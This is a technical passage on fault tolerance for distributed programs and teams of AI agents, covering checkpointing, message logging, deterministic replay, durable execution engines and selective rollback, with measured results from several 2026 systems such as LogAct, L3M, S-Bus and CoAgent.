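Many early methods were designed when sending messages was slow compared with writing to storage, so it made sense to avoid coordination. By 2002, processors and networks had become much faster, while access to stable storage had hardly changed. Elnozahy and colleagues concluded that writing the state was now the main source of overhead in a checkpoint and that the extra messages were negligible. They judged coordination better overall because independent saving writes about the same amount of state, so it gains almost nothing and still risks the domino effect.

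Practitioners have largely followed this advice. Abdel Azeem and Helal call coordinated checkpointing the most widely used approach for distributed programs and describe communication-induced checkpointing as impractical. Their paper was posted online in 2023 but dates from 2014.

Stream-processing engines, which process data continuously as it arrives, also coordinate their checkpoints. Engines such as Apache Flink and Google Cloud Dataflow use an algorithm derived from Chandy and Lamport's, according to *StreamGuard* (Nguyen, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026). They insert markers called barriers into the data stream. In Flink, a worker that receives a barrier pauses, saves its state and passes the barrier to the next stage. After a failure, the engine returns to the last complete set of checkpoints and replays the input from there.

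The 2002 argument compares the overhead of sending messages with that of writing state, but largely leaves out the time workers spend waiting. In the usual barrier scheme, a worker with several inputs waits for a barrier on each of them before it saves, so one slow worker can delay the whole checkpoint. If the stream contains a loop, a worker may wait forever, because the barrier it needs can arrive only after it has passed one on. Chandy and Lamport's original algorithm avoids this wait because a process saves its state at the first marker and separately records messages that arrive on its other inputs before their markers.

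In *CheckMate* (2024), Siachamis and colleagues compared all three approaches on streaming workloads. When the work was spread evenly, coordinated checkpointing performed best and uncoordinated checkpointing came close. When some workers had much more to do than others, uncoordinated checkpointing performed better.

Nguyen and colleagues tested independent saving under very frequent failures. They used a program that reconstructs three-dimensional images from X-ray data, which normally takes about 200 seconds, and set a deadline of 1,000 seconds. The Flink version was 25% slower than the original program even without failures. With 16 workers and a failure about every 40 seconds, the Flink version missed the deadline because its barriers couldn't reliably get through. Their own system, StreamGuard, lets each worker save separately. It added less than 1% to the running time without failures.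 With 16 workers and a failure every five seconds, it stayed within 20% of the ideal time.

This is strong evidence for StreamGuard as a whole but weaker evidence against coordination. The workers process separate parts of the data and don't depend on each other's results, so they can save independently without risking a domino effect. StreamGuard also uses a different message queue and writes checkpoints in the background, while Flink's workers pause to save. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from removing the barriers.

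Teams of agents are less suited to independent saving, because they send tasks and results back and forth. One agent may answer in seconds while another runs tests for ten minutes, so stopping everyone would waste a lot of time. A barrier scheme that waits for every input could deadlock. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm looks like a better fit, because a busy agent could finish its current step before saving while the others kept working. However, a failure before it saved would send the team back to the previous snapshot. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, as none of these experiments involved agents.

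### How often to save

Saving more often takes more time, but a failure then destroys less work. Suppose a save takes *C* seconds, failures come every *m* seconds on average, and the system saves every *W* seconds. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*W* of the time. Each failure destroys about *W*/2 seconds of work, so failures waste a fraction *W*/(2*m*) of the time. The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula, *W* = √(2*mC*).

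If a save takes 0.2 seconds and a failure comes every 40 seconds, the best interval is 4 seconds, and saves and lost work together take up about 10% of the time. If failures come once a day, the best interval is about three minutes, and saves and lost work take up about 0.2%. Saving every ten minutes instead would raise that only to about 0.4%. This fits Elnozahy and colleagues' observation that the exact interval rarely matters in practice.

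The timing of saves matters more when failures are frequent or the time a save takes varies. Nguyen and colleagues tried fixed schedules on the X-ray program. Saving at every step kept the program running when failures were frequent, but when they were rare it could more than triple the running time, because the workers competed for storage. Saving at every fourth step took less time but didn't protect the program well enough when failures were frequent. StreamGuard's workers therefore measure how long their saves take and adjust the interval between saves as they run.

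The best interval also depends on how many workers have to roll back after a failure. If any failure makes all 16 workers roll back, *m* is the time between failures anywhere in the system, which is 40 seconds if each worker fails every 640 seconds. A worker that recovers alone loses work only when it fails itself, so its *m* is 640 seconds and its best interval is 16 seconds instead of 4. Nguyen and colleagues use the system-wide figure even though their workers recover alone, so StreamGuard saves more often than it should by this simple calculation.

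## Logging events so that a run can be replayed

Logging avoids most of the losses of relying on checkpoints alone. Between checkpoints, a process records everything that influences it. After a failure, it returns to its latest checkpoint and uses the record to repeat its work exactly. It sends the same messages as before, so their receivers don't have to roll back.

In the P and Q example, Q fails at minute 65 and restarts from its checkpoint at minute 50. It repeats the last 15 minutes of work, including the message it sent P at minute 52. The resent message has the same number as the original, so P can recognise and ignore it. P keeps running and loses no work. Without a log, the two processes lost 130 process-minutes of work to the same failure.

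### What has to be recorded

Replay depends on the piecewise-deterministic assumption, which treats a run as a series of intervals that each start with a nondeterministic event. An event is nondeterministic if the process's earlier state does not determine its outcome. The usual example is the arrival of a message. Within an interval, a process that starts from the same state and meets the same event always does the same thing. Sending a message is therefore deterministic, because the starting state and the event determine what the process sends.

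The assumption also requires the software to identify every nondeterministic event and record enough to repeat it. This record is the event's determinant. For a message's arrival, *Message Logging* (Alvisi and Marzullo, 1998) uses four items: the sender, the number the sender gave the message, the receiver, and the message's place in the order the receiver processed its messages. The determinant doesn't include the message's text, which the sender can in principle produce again by replaying its own run, so saving the text only makes recovery faster.

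Messages are not the only source of nondeterminism. Programs also ask the operating system for things, and Elnozahy and colleagues sort these requests into three groups:

- Some always return the same answer, such as a request for the name of the user who owns the program. They need no record.
- Some ask about surroundings that may change, such as the time of day. The system records the answer and returns it during replay without asking again.
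- Some change the program's surroundings, such as a request for more memory. The system records the result but also has to carry out the request again, because the failure undid the change.

Programs whose threads share memory are harder to replay, because the result can depend on the order in which the threads read and write. Some systems record this order by making threads take a lock before each access. If a programmer forgets a lock, the run may not be replayable.

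### When a missing record creates an orphan

Suppose Q is an agent that calls a language model at minute 51. Based on the reply, Q tells P at minute 52 to use a particular database. Q then fails and loses its record of the reply. When Q recovers and calls the model again, the new reply may lead it to choose a different database. P would then be an orphan, because it would be following an instruction that the recovered Q never gave.

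The no-orphans condition states what prevents this. For each nondeterministic event *e*:

- Stable(*e*) is true if the determinant of *e* is on stable storage.
- Depend(*e*) is the set of processes whose state depends on *e*. It contains the process where *e* happened and every process that *e* has influenced through later messages.
- Log(*e*) is the set of processes that hold a copy of the determinant in working memory.

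The condition is then:

∀*e*: ¬Stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*)

In words, if an event's determinant is not on stable storage, every process that depends on the event holds a copy of it.

Alvisi and Marzullo derive the condition from the definition of an orphan. Let *C* be the set of processes that crash. A surviving process is an orphan if it depends on some event *e* and every process with a copy of its determinant is in *C*. To avoid orphans, whenever *C* contains all of Log(*e*), it must also contain all of Depend(*e*). This must hold for every *C*, including when *C* is exactly Log(*e*), so Depend(*e*) must be contained in Log(*e*), which is the condition above.

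Logging protocols use the condition in three main ways. Pessimistic logging satisfies a stricter version of it, optimistic logging allows temporary violations, and causal logging satisfies it by spreading copies of the determinants.

### Pessimistic logging

In pessimistic logging, a process writes each event's determinant to stable storage before the event can affect anything. The method is called pessimistic because it assumes that a failure could follow any event. No process ever depends on an event whose determinant is not in stable storage, which is written ¬Stable(*e*) ⇒ |Depend(*e*)| = 0.

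Q would store the model's reply at minute 51 before acting on it. After the failure, it could repeat its run up to minute 65. Recovery involves only the process that failed, and each process needs to keep only its latest checkpoint and the determinants recorded since. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, every commercial system with message logging at the time of their survey used pessimistic logging because it makes recovery simpler.

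However, the process has to wait for storage at every event. A common relaxation lets a process act on an event immediately, as long as it stores the determinant before communicating with other processes or the outside world. The condition becomes |Depend(*e*)| ≤ 1. One write can then cover several events, but a crash before the write may lose the most recent messages. For example, an agent might accept an instruction from a user and crash before storing it, leaving the user to believe the agent is working on it.

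Sender-based logging avoids waiting for a disk by keeping the record in the sender's working memory. It takes two steps:

1. Before sending a message, the sender keeps a copy of its content.
2. The receiver acknowledges the message and reports its place in the processing order. The sender adds this to its copy.

In the pessimistic version, the receiver can't send messages until it has confirmation that the sender has completed the record. If the receiver fails, the senders resend the messages it received, in the original order. The basic method tolerates only one failure at a time, because a sender that also crashes loses its records. It also can't record events inside a process, because these have no sender to keep a copy.

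### Optimistic logging

In optimistic logging, a process keeps determinants in working memory and writes them to stable storage later. It doesn't wait for these writes, so it runs faster when nothing fails. If it crashes before a write finishes, other processes may become orphans, which recovery has to roll back.

Suppose Q's record of the reply at minute 51 had not reached storage when Q failed. Q can then replay its run only up to that call. P received the message Q sent based on that reply at minute 55, so P has to undo everything from then on. P's checkpoint from minute 60 depends on the message, so P returns to its checkpoint from minute 40 and replays its own log until just before minute 55. This replay reproduces the message P sent at minute 42, so Q does not have to go back any further.

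P's return to minute 40 started the next step of the domino effect because P had no log. A log would let P replay its run and stop before any recorded event, so the rollback would undo only work that depended on the missing record.

To find the orphans, processes have to track their dependencies on one another. In direct tracking, each message carries the number of the sender's current interval, and the recovery procedure reconstructs the full chain of dependencies after a failure. In transitive tracking, each process keeps a list giving, for every process in the system, the number of the latest interval it depends on. Messages then carry more data, but a process can use its own list to check whether it is an orphan. In *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing*, Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved that there is always a single most recent state to which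 the system can recover, and that this state never moves backwards as the run continues.

If the processes don't coordinate recovery, one failure can still make a process roll back more than once. Suppose each process announces its rollback to all the others, and an orphan rolls back whenever it receives an announcement that affects it. Process P₀ fails and announces the failure. P₁ rolls back and announces its own rollback. If P₂ receives P₁'s announcement first, it rolls back once for P₁ and then further when P₀'s announcement arrives.

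In the worst case, each process rolls back once for the original failure and once for every rollback of the processes between P₀ and itself. P₁ rolls back once, P₂ twice, and P₃ 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 times. In general, P*ᵢ* rolls back 2^(*i*−1) times, so a single failure could make P₁₀ roll back 512 times.

One solution is to announce only failures, not the rollbacks they cause. A process that tracks indirect dependencies can determine from the announcement of P₀'s failure how far to roll back, so it rolls back at most once. Alternatively, each rollback announcement can include the failure announcement that caused it. P₂ would then learn about both from the first announcement to arrive.

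### Causal logging

Causal logging avoids both the waiting and the orphans. When a process sends a message, it attaches any determinants it holds that are not yet stable. The receiver saves these in its working memory before processing the message. Any process that comes to depend on an event therefore receives the event's determinant at the same time.

Under this method, Q's message at minute 52 would include its record of the model's reply. After the failure, Q would get the record back from P and repeat its choice of database. If Q had also called the model at minute 58 but sent nothing afterwards, that second reply would be lost, and Q would have to call the model again. No other process depended on the old reply, so a different one would do no harm.

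The three methods give the following results if Q fails at minute 65 and, under the optimistic and causal methods, neither reply has reached stable storage:

| Method | Q can repeat its run up to | Effect on P | Process-minutes of work that replay can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | minute 65 | none | 0 |
| Optimistic | minute 51 | returns to its state at minute 55 | 24 |
| Causal | minute 58 | none | 7 |

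Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel's *Manetho* describes a causal system in which each process keeps a graph of all the events that influenced its state. Each message carries only the changes to the graph since the last message between the same two processes, because sending the whole graph every time would take too much bandwidth. Recovery is more complex, because a restarting process has to collect the pieces of its history from the other processes.

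Copies on several machines can also replace stable storage. If at most *f* machines can fail at once, a determinant held on *f* + 1 machines is safe because at least one copy survives. When *f* is 1, P doesn't have to attach the record of the reply to messages it sends to a third process once both P and Q hold that record. If P and Q then fail together, both copies are lost and the third process may become an orphan.

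The copies have to be on machines that fail separately. Ten subagents running on one server may hold ten copies of a determinant, but if the server crashes, all ten are lost.

### How the methods compare

Elnozahy and colleagues compare the three kinds of logging with the three kinds of checkpointing. They also compare how quickly each method can release outputs, which depends on a separate calculation.

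| Method | Assumes piecewise determinism | Deleting old records | Checkpoints kept per process | Domino effect | Orphans | Furthest rollback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated checkpointing | No | Complex | Several | Possible | Possible | No limit | Complex |
| Coordinated checkpointing | No | Simple | One | No | No | Last joint checkpoint | Simple |
| Communication-induced checkpointing | No | Complex | Several | No | Possible | Perhaps several checkpoints | Complex |
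| Pessimistic logging | Yes | Simple | One | No | No | Last checkpoint | Simple |
| Optimistic logging | Yes | Complex | Several | No | Possible | Perhaps several checkpoints | Complex |
| Causal logging | Yes | Complex | One | No | No | Last checkpoint | Complex |

The table leaves out speed during normal running. Elnozahy and colleagues found that all the methods perform reasonably well, and that storage speed and checkpoint frequency matter more than the choice of method. Rao, Alvisi and Vin made the first experimental comparison of recovery speed in *The Cost of Recovery in Message Logging Protocols*, and found that optimistic logging recovers well. Some methods that never create orphans, such as sender-based pessimistic logging, may recover slowly.

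A system can combine logging with coordinated checkpoints. Elnozahy and colleagues report that logging performs better with coordinated checkpoints than with independent ones. In a sender-based system, the combination also removes the need to copy the logs to disk. Because coordinated checkpoints already prevent the domino effect, the main benefit of adding logging is faster release of outputs.

*Egida*, by Rao, Alvisi and Vin, matches logging methods to applications. Optimistic logging suits programs that seldom communicate with the outside world and can tolerate the rollback of processes that didn't fail. Pessimistic and causal logging suit programs that communicate with it often, and pessimistic logging is better when recovery must be fast and simple. By this test, an agent that sends emails or makes payments should use pessimistic logging.

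### What an agent has to record

Most of the software around a language model is ordinary code, which can be made deterministic. The nondeterminism comes from a few places, so an agent's log needs to contain:

- each reply from the model, including any tool calls it asks for;
- the result of each tool call, including errors and timeouts;
- each message from a user or another agent;
- the order in which all of these arrived;
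- any times, random numbers or new identifiers that the software used.

The order in which results arrive matters even when their contents stay the same. If an agent runs two searches at once, the result that arrives first may appear first in the model's input, which can change the model's reply.

An agent's determinants are larger than those in the classical model. Alvisi and Marzullo could leave the text of a message out of its determinant because the sender could produce it again. A language model usually samples its words at random, so the agent has to store the text of each reply. Sender-based logging doesn't help, because the company that serves the model isn't part of the recovery system and may not keep a copy.

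During replay, the agent's software reads each model reply and tool result from the log. It makes no model calls, so it may repeat 15 minutes of work in a few seconds. If the software calls the model again, it starts a new run from the same checkpoint. The new run may be just as good, but it may not match what other agents received from the old run.

Tool calls fall into the same three groups as requests to the operating system. A web search is like a request for the time of day, so replay should return the recorded result. Creating a file in a temporary workspace is like requesting memory. If the crash destroyed the workspace, the agent has to create the file again or restore it from a checkpoint. A payment also changes something, but the crash doesn't undo it, so replay should return the recorded receipt without making the payment again. This works only if the receipt reached the log before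 the crash.

Waiting for the log, the usual objection to pessimistic logging, matters much less for agents because a model call takes far longer than a write to storage. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an agent that wrote, compiled and ran a small C program. The task took about 30 seconds and produced about 80 kilobytes of log, 70 of them the agent's standing instructions. Model calls took most of that time, even when the log was stored remotely across several regions. This was one simple task, and an agent that handles large files would produce a larger log, but the gap in speed is wide enough that the wait should rarely matter.

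### Durable execution engines

Durable execution engines, such as Temporal, Restate and DBOS, already work this way. They run a program as a series of steps and store the result of each one. After a crash, the engine runs the program again from the beginning. When it reaches a step with a stored result, it returns that result instead of repeating the step. The code between the steps has to be deterministic, so programmers must put anything unpredictable, including model calls, inside a step.

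Balakrishnan and colleagues doubt that these engines suit agents, arguing that a developer must lay out the possible paths through the program in advance, while an agent chooses each step as it goes. This objection seems too strong. A loop that calls the model, runs the tool it chose and repeats is deterministic once the engine has stored the replies, even though nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. Their other objection is more serious. The engines rely on a developer to define an action that offsets each step if it has to be undone, and there may be no such action for code that a model has just written.

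Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested whether software for agents handles recovery correctly. He wrote a contract of six properties that a system should satisfy when it resumes a run:

- **Prefix continuation:** the run continues from the last state in durable storage, or from an equal state rebuilt from the log.
- **Effect exactly-once:** a completed external action does not happen again on the same branch of the run.
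- **Fork determinism:** if a user deliberately branches a run and gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer.
- **Checkpoint validity:** the system refuses to save a state that breaks its own format rules.
- **Consume-once:** one approval can be used only once.
- **Recovery determinism:** two recoveries from identical records make the same decisions about what to skip and what to run again.

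Under the contract, the system may replay code as long as it takes the result of every earlier external action from the record and arrives at the same state.

Khan tested five agent frameworks using simple programs without a model, and kept a separate record of every external action. No two frameworks behaved alike. Once a task had finished and its result was in durable storage, LangGraph reused the result if the run paused for a person's approval and then resumed. If the run crashed instead, LangGraph repeated the task, although its documentation says that it stores results to avoid this. Khan also killed a two-task run after each of its five writes to storage. LangGraph repeated finished work in all four cases where the run was incomplete.

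LangGraph had therefore stored the determinant, but its recovery code didn't use it after a crash. A developer who checked only that the results were in the database would have missed the problem.

A duplicated action can also leave no trace in the recovered state. In Khan's test, CrewAI, another framework, rebuilt the state from its initial values and ran a completed step again, although its documentation says that it resumes "without re-running completed work". The final count was 11, which was correct, but the external action had happened twice.

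Khan gave DBOS the same kind of task. He killed the program after it had stored the first step's result, while it was waiting for a person's decision. A new process read the stored result, and the external action happened only once. DBOS passed every test he ran, but it took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph's own storage to respond to an approval. The test had no model calls, which would probably make up most of the waiting time in a real agent. Khan's results apply only to the versions and situations he tested, but they are good evidence that replaying stored results already works for the basic case.

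### Agents built around a log

Two systems from 2026 build the agent around a log. LogAct, built at Meta, divides an agent into four parts that communicate through a shared log. A driver calls the model and writes the proposed action to the log. Voters check the action, and a decider approves or rejects it. Once the proposal and the approval are both in durable storage, an executor carries out the action and records the result.

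The driver's state is just the conversation, and the log holds the model's replies, so a new driver can rebuild that state exactly. A new driver may start while the old one is still running, so it first writes a log entry that puts it in charge. Every part of the agent ignores proposals that the old driver adds after that entry. If the entry is number 9 and a proposal from the old driver arrives as number 10, the proposal has no effect.

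LogAct can't recover the executor this way, because repeating its commands could repeat their effects on the outside world. When an executor restarts, it writes a special entry to the log, and the driver passes the entry to the model. The model can then suggest ways to find out what happened, and these suggestions go through the voters like any other action.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this kind of recovery on an agent computing a checksum, a short code for detecting changes, for each of 2,000 folders. They stopped one unusually slow run after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent read the log, checked the output file and found where the work had stopped. It also found the cause of the delay and wrote faster code, which finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The recovery agent's investigation took 31 seconds.

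This was a new run guided by the log, not a replay. It worked well because the output file showed how much was complete and because computing a checksum twice does no harm. The researchers don't guarantee that a model will always correctly work out what happened. The result is much weaker evidence that this approach would work for a task such as sending payments, where a wrong guess can do harm.

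*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that follows a similar principle. A single process collects incoming events, adds them to an append-only log and decides what the agent should do next. It stores these decisions before it starts any model call, runs any tool or sends any message. This resembles the relaxed form of pessimistic logging, in which one write can cover several events as long as it finishes before anything leaves the process.

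L3M calculates the model's input from the log each time. Resuming an agent, rewinding it to an earlier turn and starting a copy from that turn all use the same calculation on different portions of the log. Agents can have small programs that decide how to respond to events, for example by ignoring a message or forwarding it. L3M records each decision, and a replay reads the recorded decision instead of running the program again.

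The log omits the model-specific notes that L3M adds to each request, so the log alone can't reproduce a request exactly. A more important gap is that acting on the outside world and recording the result are separate operations, so a crash between them leaves the log showing that an action started but not whether it finished. Eisenach and colleagues state that L3M does not make outside services act exactly once.

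### Replaying a mistake

An exact replay reproduces bad decisions along with good ones. If Q chose the wrong database at minute 51, and its log holds the model's reply, every recovery from minute 50 repeats that choice. Replay can also repeat a crash. If a badly formed tool result crashed the agent's software, replaying the result will probably crash it again. Pessimistic logging makes such repeats more likely, because it stores the harmful event before the damage occurs.

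Replay is therefore the right response when a machine fails, but an agent that has made a mistake needs a new run that starts before the mistake. Somebody first has to find the bad decision. L3M can then add an entry to the log that excludes later turns from the model's input without deleting them, and DBOS can start a new branch from a chosen step.

Restarting from before a decision also affects the agents that acted on that decision. If an operator discards Q's reply from minute 51, P still holds the instruction that resulted from it. P is in the same position as if the record of the reply had been lost, even though copies survive, and has to roll back to before minute 55 or correct its work another way.

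## Rolling back one agent among many

When one agent in a team makes a mistake, the others may act on it before anyone notices. The propagation rule requires every agent that relied on the mistake, directly or through another agent, to return to a point before it did so, while the rest of the team can continue.

### One wrong price

Suppose five agents spend 40 minutes preparing a sales proposal. At minute 10, agent A writes a wrong price in a shared file. B reads it at minute 12, D at minute 14 and C at minute 20. E plans the deliveries and doesn't use the price. At minute 40, a person spots the error.

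If A saved a checkpoint just before publishing the price, and the others each saved one just before reading it, the system can undo only the affected work:

| Agent | Returns to minute | Agent-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 28 |
| D | 14 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| E | keeps working | 0 |
| Total | | 104 |

Restarting the whole team would lose 200 agent-minutes. Returning everyone to a joint checkpoint from minute 5 would lose 175.

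The loss grows with the time it takes to find the error. If the person had spotted it at minute 15, before C read the price, the rollback would have lost only 9 agent-minutes.

The loss also depends on how close the checkpoints are to the reads. Suppose B's only checkpoint was from minute 5, and B sent E a product list at minute 8. Without a log to replay, rolling B back would also undo that message, and E would have to return to minute 8. The total loss would rise to 143 agent-minutes, even though the product list was correct.

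Now suppose B's checkpoint is again at minute 12, but B copied the wrong price into a shared summary at minute 25, and E read the summary at minute 30. E has to return to minute 30, which brings the total to 114 agent-minutes. The system can roll E back only if it has a record that the summary came from B's affected work. Otherwise, E will keep running with the wrong price in its plan.

### What current software restores

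B's rollback works only if everything B relies on returns to minute 12, including its conversation, its files and any programs it is running. Most current software restores only part of this. Wu and colleagues compared five systems that between them cover the three common recovery boundaries:

| System | What it saves | When it saves | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state: messages, results and pending steps | After every step | Resumes from a chosen checkpoint and runs the later steps again |
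| CrewAI | Framework state: task progress, outputs and agents' memory | By default, when a task finishes | Resumes from a chosen checkpoint and is meant to skip finished tasks |
| Hermes | Workspace files | Before changing files or running a command it recognises as destructive | Restores the files and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Workspace files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the history or both |
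| E2B | A whole sandbox: its files and the memory of its running programs | When the developer's code asks for it | Starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs. Saving an entire sandbox takes more time and storage than saving a conversation or a folder. Two research systems try to reduce this overhead. CRAB varies how much it saves according to how an agent's actions affect the operating system, and DeltaBox saves changes incrementally.

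Storage limits can also restrict what a rollback can restore. By default, Hermes skips files larger than 10 megabytes and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. If a team discovers an early mistake late, Hermes may already have deleted the checkpoint the team needs.

In a team of agents, a checkpoint of a framework, folder or sandbox may cover more or less than one agent's state. If all five agents in the price example run inside one LangGraph workflow, a single checkpoint holds the framework state of all of them, so restoring it rolls back E too. If they share a project folder, restoring the whole folder to roll back B also removes the files E has written since the folder was saved. With separate E2B sandboxes, the system could roll back B alone, but this would not restore a price file kept outside them. To roll back only some agents, a developer therefore has to keep each agent's state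 separate and keep versions of whatever the agents share.

### Five ways a correct restore can fail

Wu and colleagues measured how often recovery goes wrong even when the software restores a checkpoint exactly. They looked for five kinds of failure:

- Missing internal state: the checkpoint leaves out something inside the system that the agent needs, such as the file behind a saved "validated" mark.
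- Inconsistent saved state: the restored parts come from different moments, such as an old file and a newer record that its tests passed.
- External mismatch: the restored state relies on a fact about the outside world that has since changed.
- Divergent replay: the agent repeats some work and gets a different result. For example, a random selection of tests finds a defect, but the agent crashes before recording it. After recovery, a different selection misses the defect, and the agent releases the faulty program.
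- Unrecorded external effects: an action has a lasting effect outside the system, but the rollback removes the agent's record of it. For example, an agent creates a cloud credential (a key that gives access to a service) and crashes before noting its identifier. After recovery it creates another, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it.

The evaluation used 347 task traces from two benchmarks. TerminalBench, which tests agents on command-line work, supplied 241. AgentBench supplied 106, covering operating systems, databases and a simulated household. Running every task on all five systems gave 1,735 executions.

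After each execution, the researchers picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it using the system's own recovery feature and ran the later work again. Four agents did the analysis. One recorded the run, another reconstructed which states each event depended on, a third flagged possible failures, and a fourth checked whether those failures occurred after recovery. The researchers then inspected all the cases by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real and that the agents had missed about one in a thousand.

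The table shows how many executions had each failure, out of 347 per system:

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All 1,735 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Inconsistent saved state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 (28.2%) |
| External mismatch | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 (11.4%) |
| Divergent replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (67.7%) |
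| Unrecorded external effects | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2.3%) |

The recovery boundaries explain the first two rows. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state at a single moment, so it is internally consistent, but they don't save the files. Hermes and Cline save the files but can restore the files and the conversation to different moments, and all 489 cases of inconsistent state came from these two. E2B had neither failure because it captures files and memory together. This protection covers only the sandbox, so a framework that keeps its conversation record elsewhere could still have both problems.

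CrewAI's zero for external mismatch is less impressive than it looks because, in this experiment, its checkpoint came at the start of the task, before the agent had learned anything about the outside world that could go out of date.

In many other cases, saved state referred to the outside world in vague terms. The researchers counted 1,357 such references, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". After a rollback, "now" refers to a different time. They recommend saving the actual time, version or identifier instead, which would also help agents that read one another's notes.

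Divergent replay was common even with E2B, because restoring a sandbox doesn't determine what the model will write next. The researchers repeated the later work three times and counted a failure if a result that mattered to the task changed. Some of these failures were probably just as good as the original runs, though in a team even those could leave other agents as orphans. Replays diverged more easily when the saved state left the next step open, for example by omitting the order of work or the conditions for success.

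The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects mainly reflects the choice of tasks. Most of them involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so there were no external effects to record. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents that send emails or make payments would leave those effects unrecorded. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, on 96 workflows with lasting external actions, recovery failed in most cases.

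These percentages show how often restoring a random checkpoint left the agent in a hazardous state, not how often a task would end badly. Wu and colleagues warn against using them to rank the systems, because the systems saved checkpoints at different points. Every execution involved one agent and its tools, so the experiment didn't measure how failures spread through a team.

### Influence without a message

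To roll back only some of the agents in a team, the system needs a record of which agents influenced which. In the classical model, it can build this record from messages. But AI agents also influence one another through shared files, summaries and long-term memory, often without knowing who will read what they write.

Summaries are particularly hard to trace because they combine facts from several sources. E may see the wrong price in B's summary with no sign that it came from A's file. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in agents that keep information between tasks. A summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the agent's search favours it. Condensing a record can remove the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. Deleting the original record may leave copies of its content elsewhere in memory.

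Long-term memory can also carry the problem into later runs. If B has stored the wrong price in its memory, restoring the project files won't stop B from using that price next week. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving information in memory than to governing or recovering it.

An agent's work can also depend on the absence of something. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from programming. One agent searches a project for uses of an old setting, finds none and deletes the setting. Meanwhile, another agent sees the setting and writes code that uses it. They edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the merged program is broken. To detect this dependency, the system has to record the first agent's search as well as the files it opened.

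A plan for the team may not include these dependencies. In another example from Mraz and colleagues, three agents wait for a fourth to change a shared component and then update the code that uses it. One of the three still relies on a part of the component that the fourth has removed. The tasks run in the right order, but nobody has planned for that dependency, and it becomes apparent only when the final tests fail.

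### Tracking what agents read and write

Mraz and colleagues propose recording a footprint for each task, meaning everything the task reads and writes in the agent's own context and files, in the plan held by the orchestrator (the software that assigns tasks), and in any outside systems. To undo a task, the orchestrator would reverse the task's writes and also undo the tasks that read them, which applies the propagation rule to shared data instead of messages. Unrelated tasks would continue.

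The safest approach is to record everything an agent sees through its tools and instructions. But an agent that searches a whole project would then seem to depend on every file in it, and a rollback could spread much further than necessary. Tracking individual functions instead of whole files would be more precise, though Mraz and colleagues leave open which level of detail is right.

An experiment on four coding tasks tested part of this idea. On one task, running the agents in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but the plan missed some dependencies, which caused errors. The planner then studied the failed plan and added the missing dependencies. With this change, the agents finished correctly and were still 1.23 times as fast as running one after another. This supports tracking dependencies, but the experiment did not test selective rollback.

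*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a way to collect part of the footprint automatically. The S-Bus system handles agents' requests to a store of shared documents and logs which version of each document an agent fetches. When the agent tries to save its work, S-Bus rejects the save if any of those documents has since changed, and the agent has to read the new version and revise. In a planning task, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated view when this check was off, and none of 638 did when it was on.

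However, the log misses much of what agents use. In Khan's main test, requests made during a step accounted for only 26.1% of the items that agents referred to in that step. An agent can use a document it fetched earlier without fetching it again. Counting everything the agent has fetched during the session captures more, but Khan estimates that this still covers less than 70% of what agents use. A rollback that relied on this log alone could miss affected agents.

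S-Bus works when each agent writes its own document and reads shared ones. When several agents wrote to one document, preserving all their contributions made contradictions more common.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model to limit how much work an agent has to redo. In one test, agent 1 repairs services that are running a faulty software version, and agent 2 creates a trial copy of one of them. Agent 2 reads the faulty version number before agent 1 makes the repair, and agent 1 lists the services before the trial copy exists. Both agents report success, but the trial copy has the faulty software.

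CoAgent prevents this as follows:

1. It ranks the agents when they start.
2. Each tool declares what it reads and writes.
3. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent adds a notice to the later agent's context.
4. The later agent's model decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected actions.

In the test, agent 2 corrected one setting and kept the rest of its work. The repair took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds when agent 2 had to start over. If two writes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the misplaced one with an action that the tool prepared in advance, then applies both in rank order.

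The ranking prevents agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent sets *x* to half of *y*, while another sets *y* to half of *x*. If each receives a notice whenever the other changes its value, neither will ever finish. CoAgent sends notices only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, so the later agent adjusts its value once and stops.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials each. Compared with running the agents one after another, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens, locking shared data was only 1.04 times as fast, and restarting an agent after a conflict was slower and used 83% more tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

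In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. In the price example, B, C and D would each need a notice. If each independently had a 5% chance of misjudging its notice, the chance that at least one kept the wrong price would be about 14%. But the repair could be much smaller than a rollback. C might need to change one line instead of discarding 20 minutes of work.

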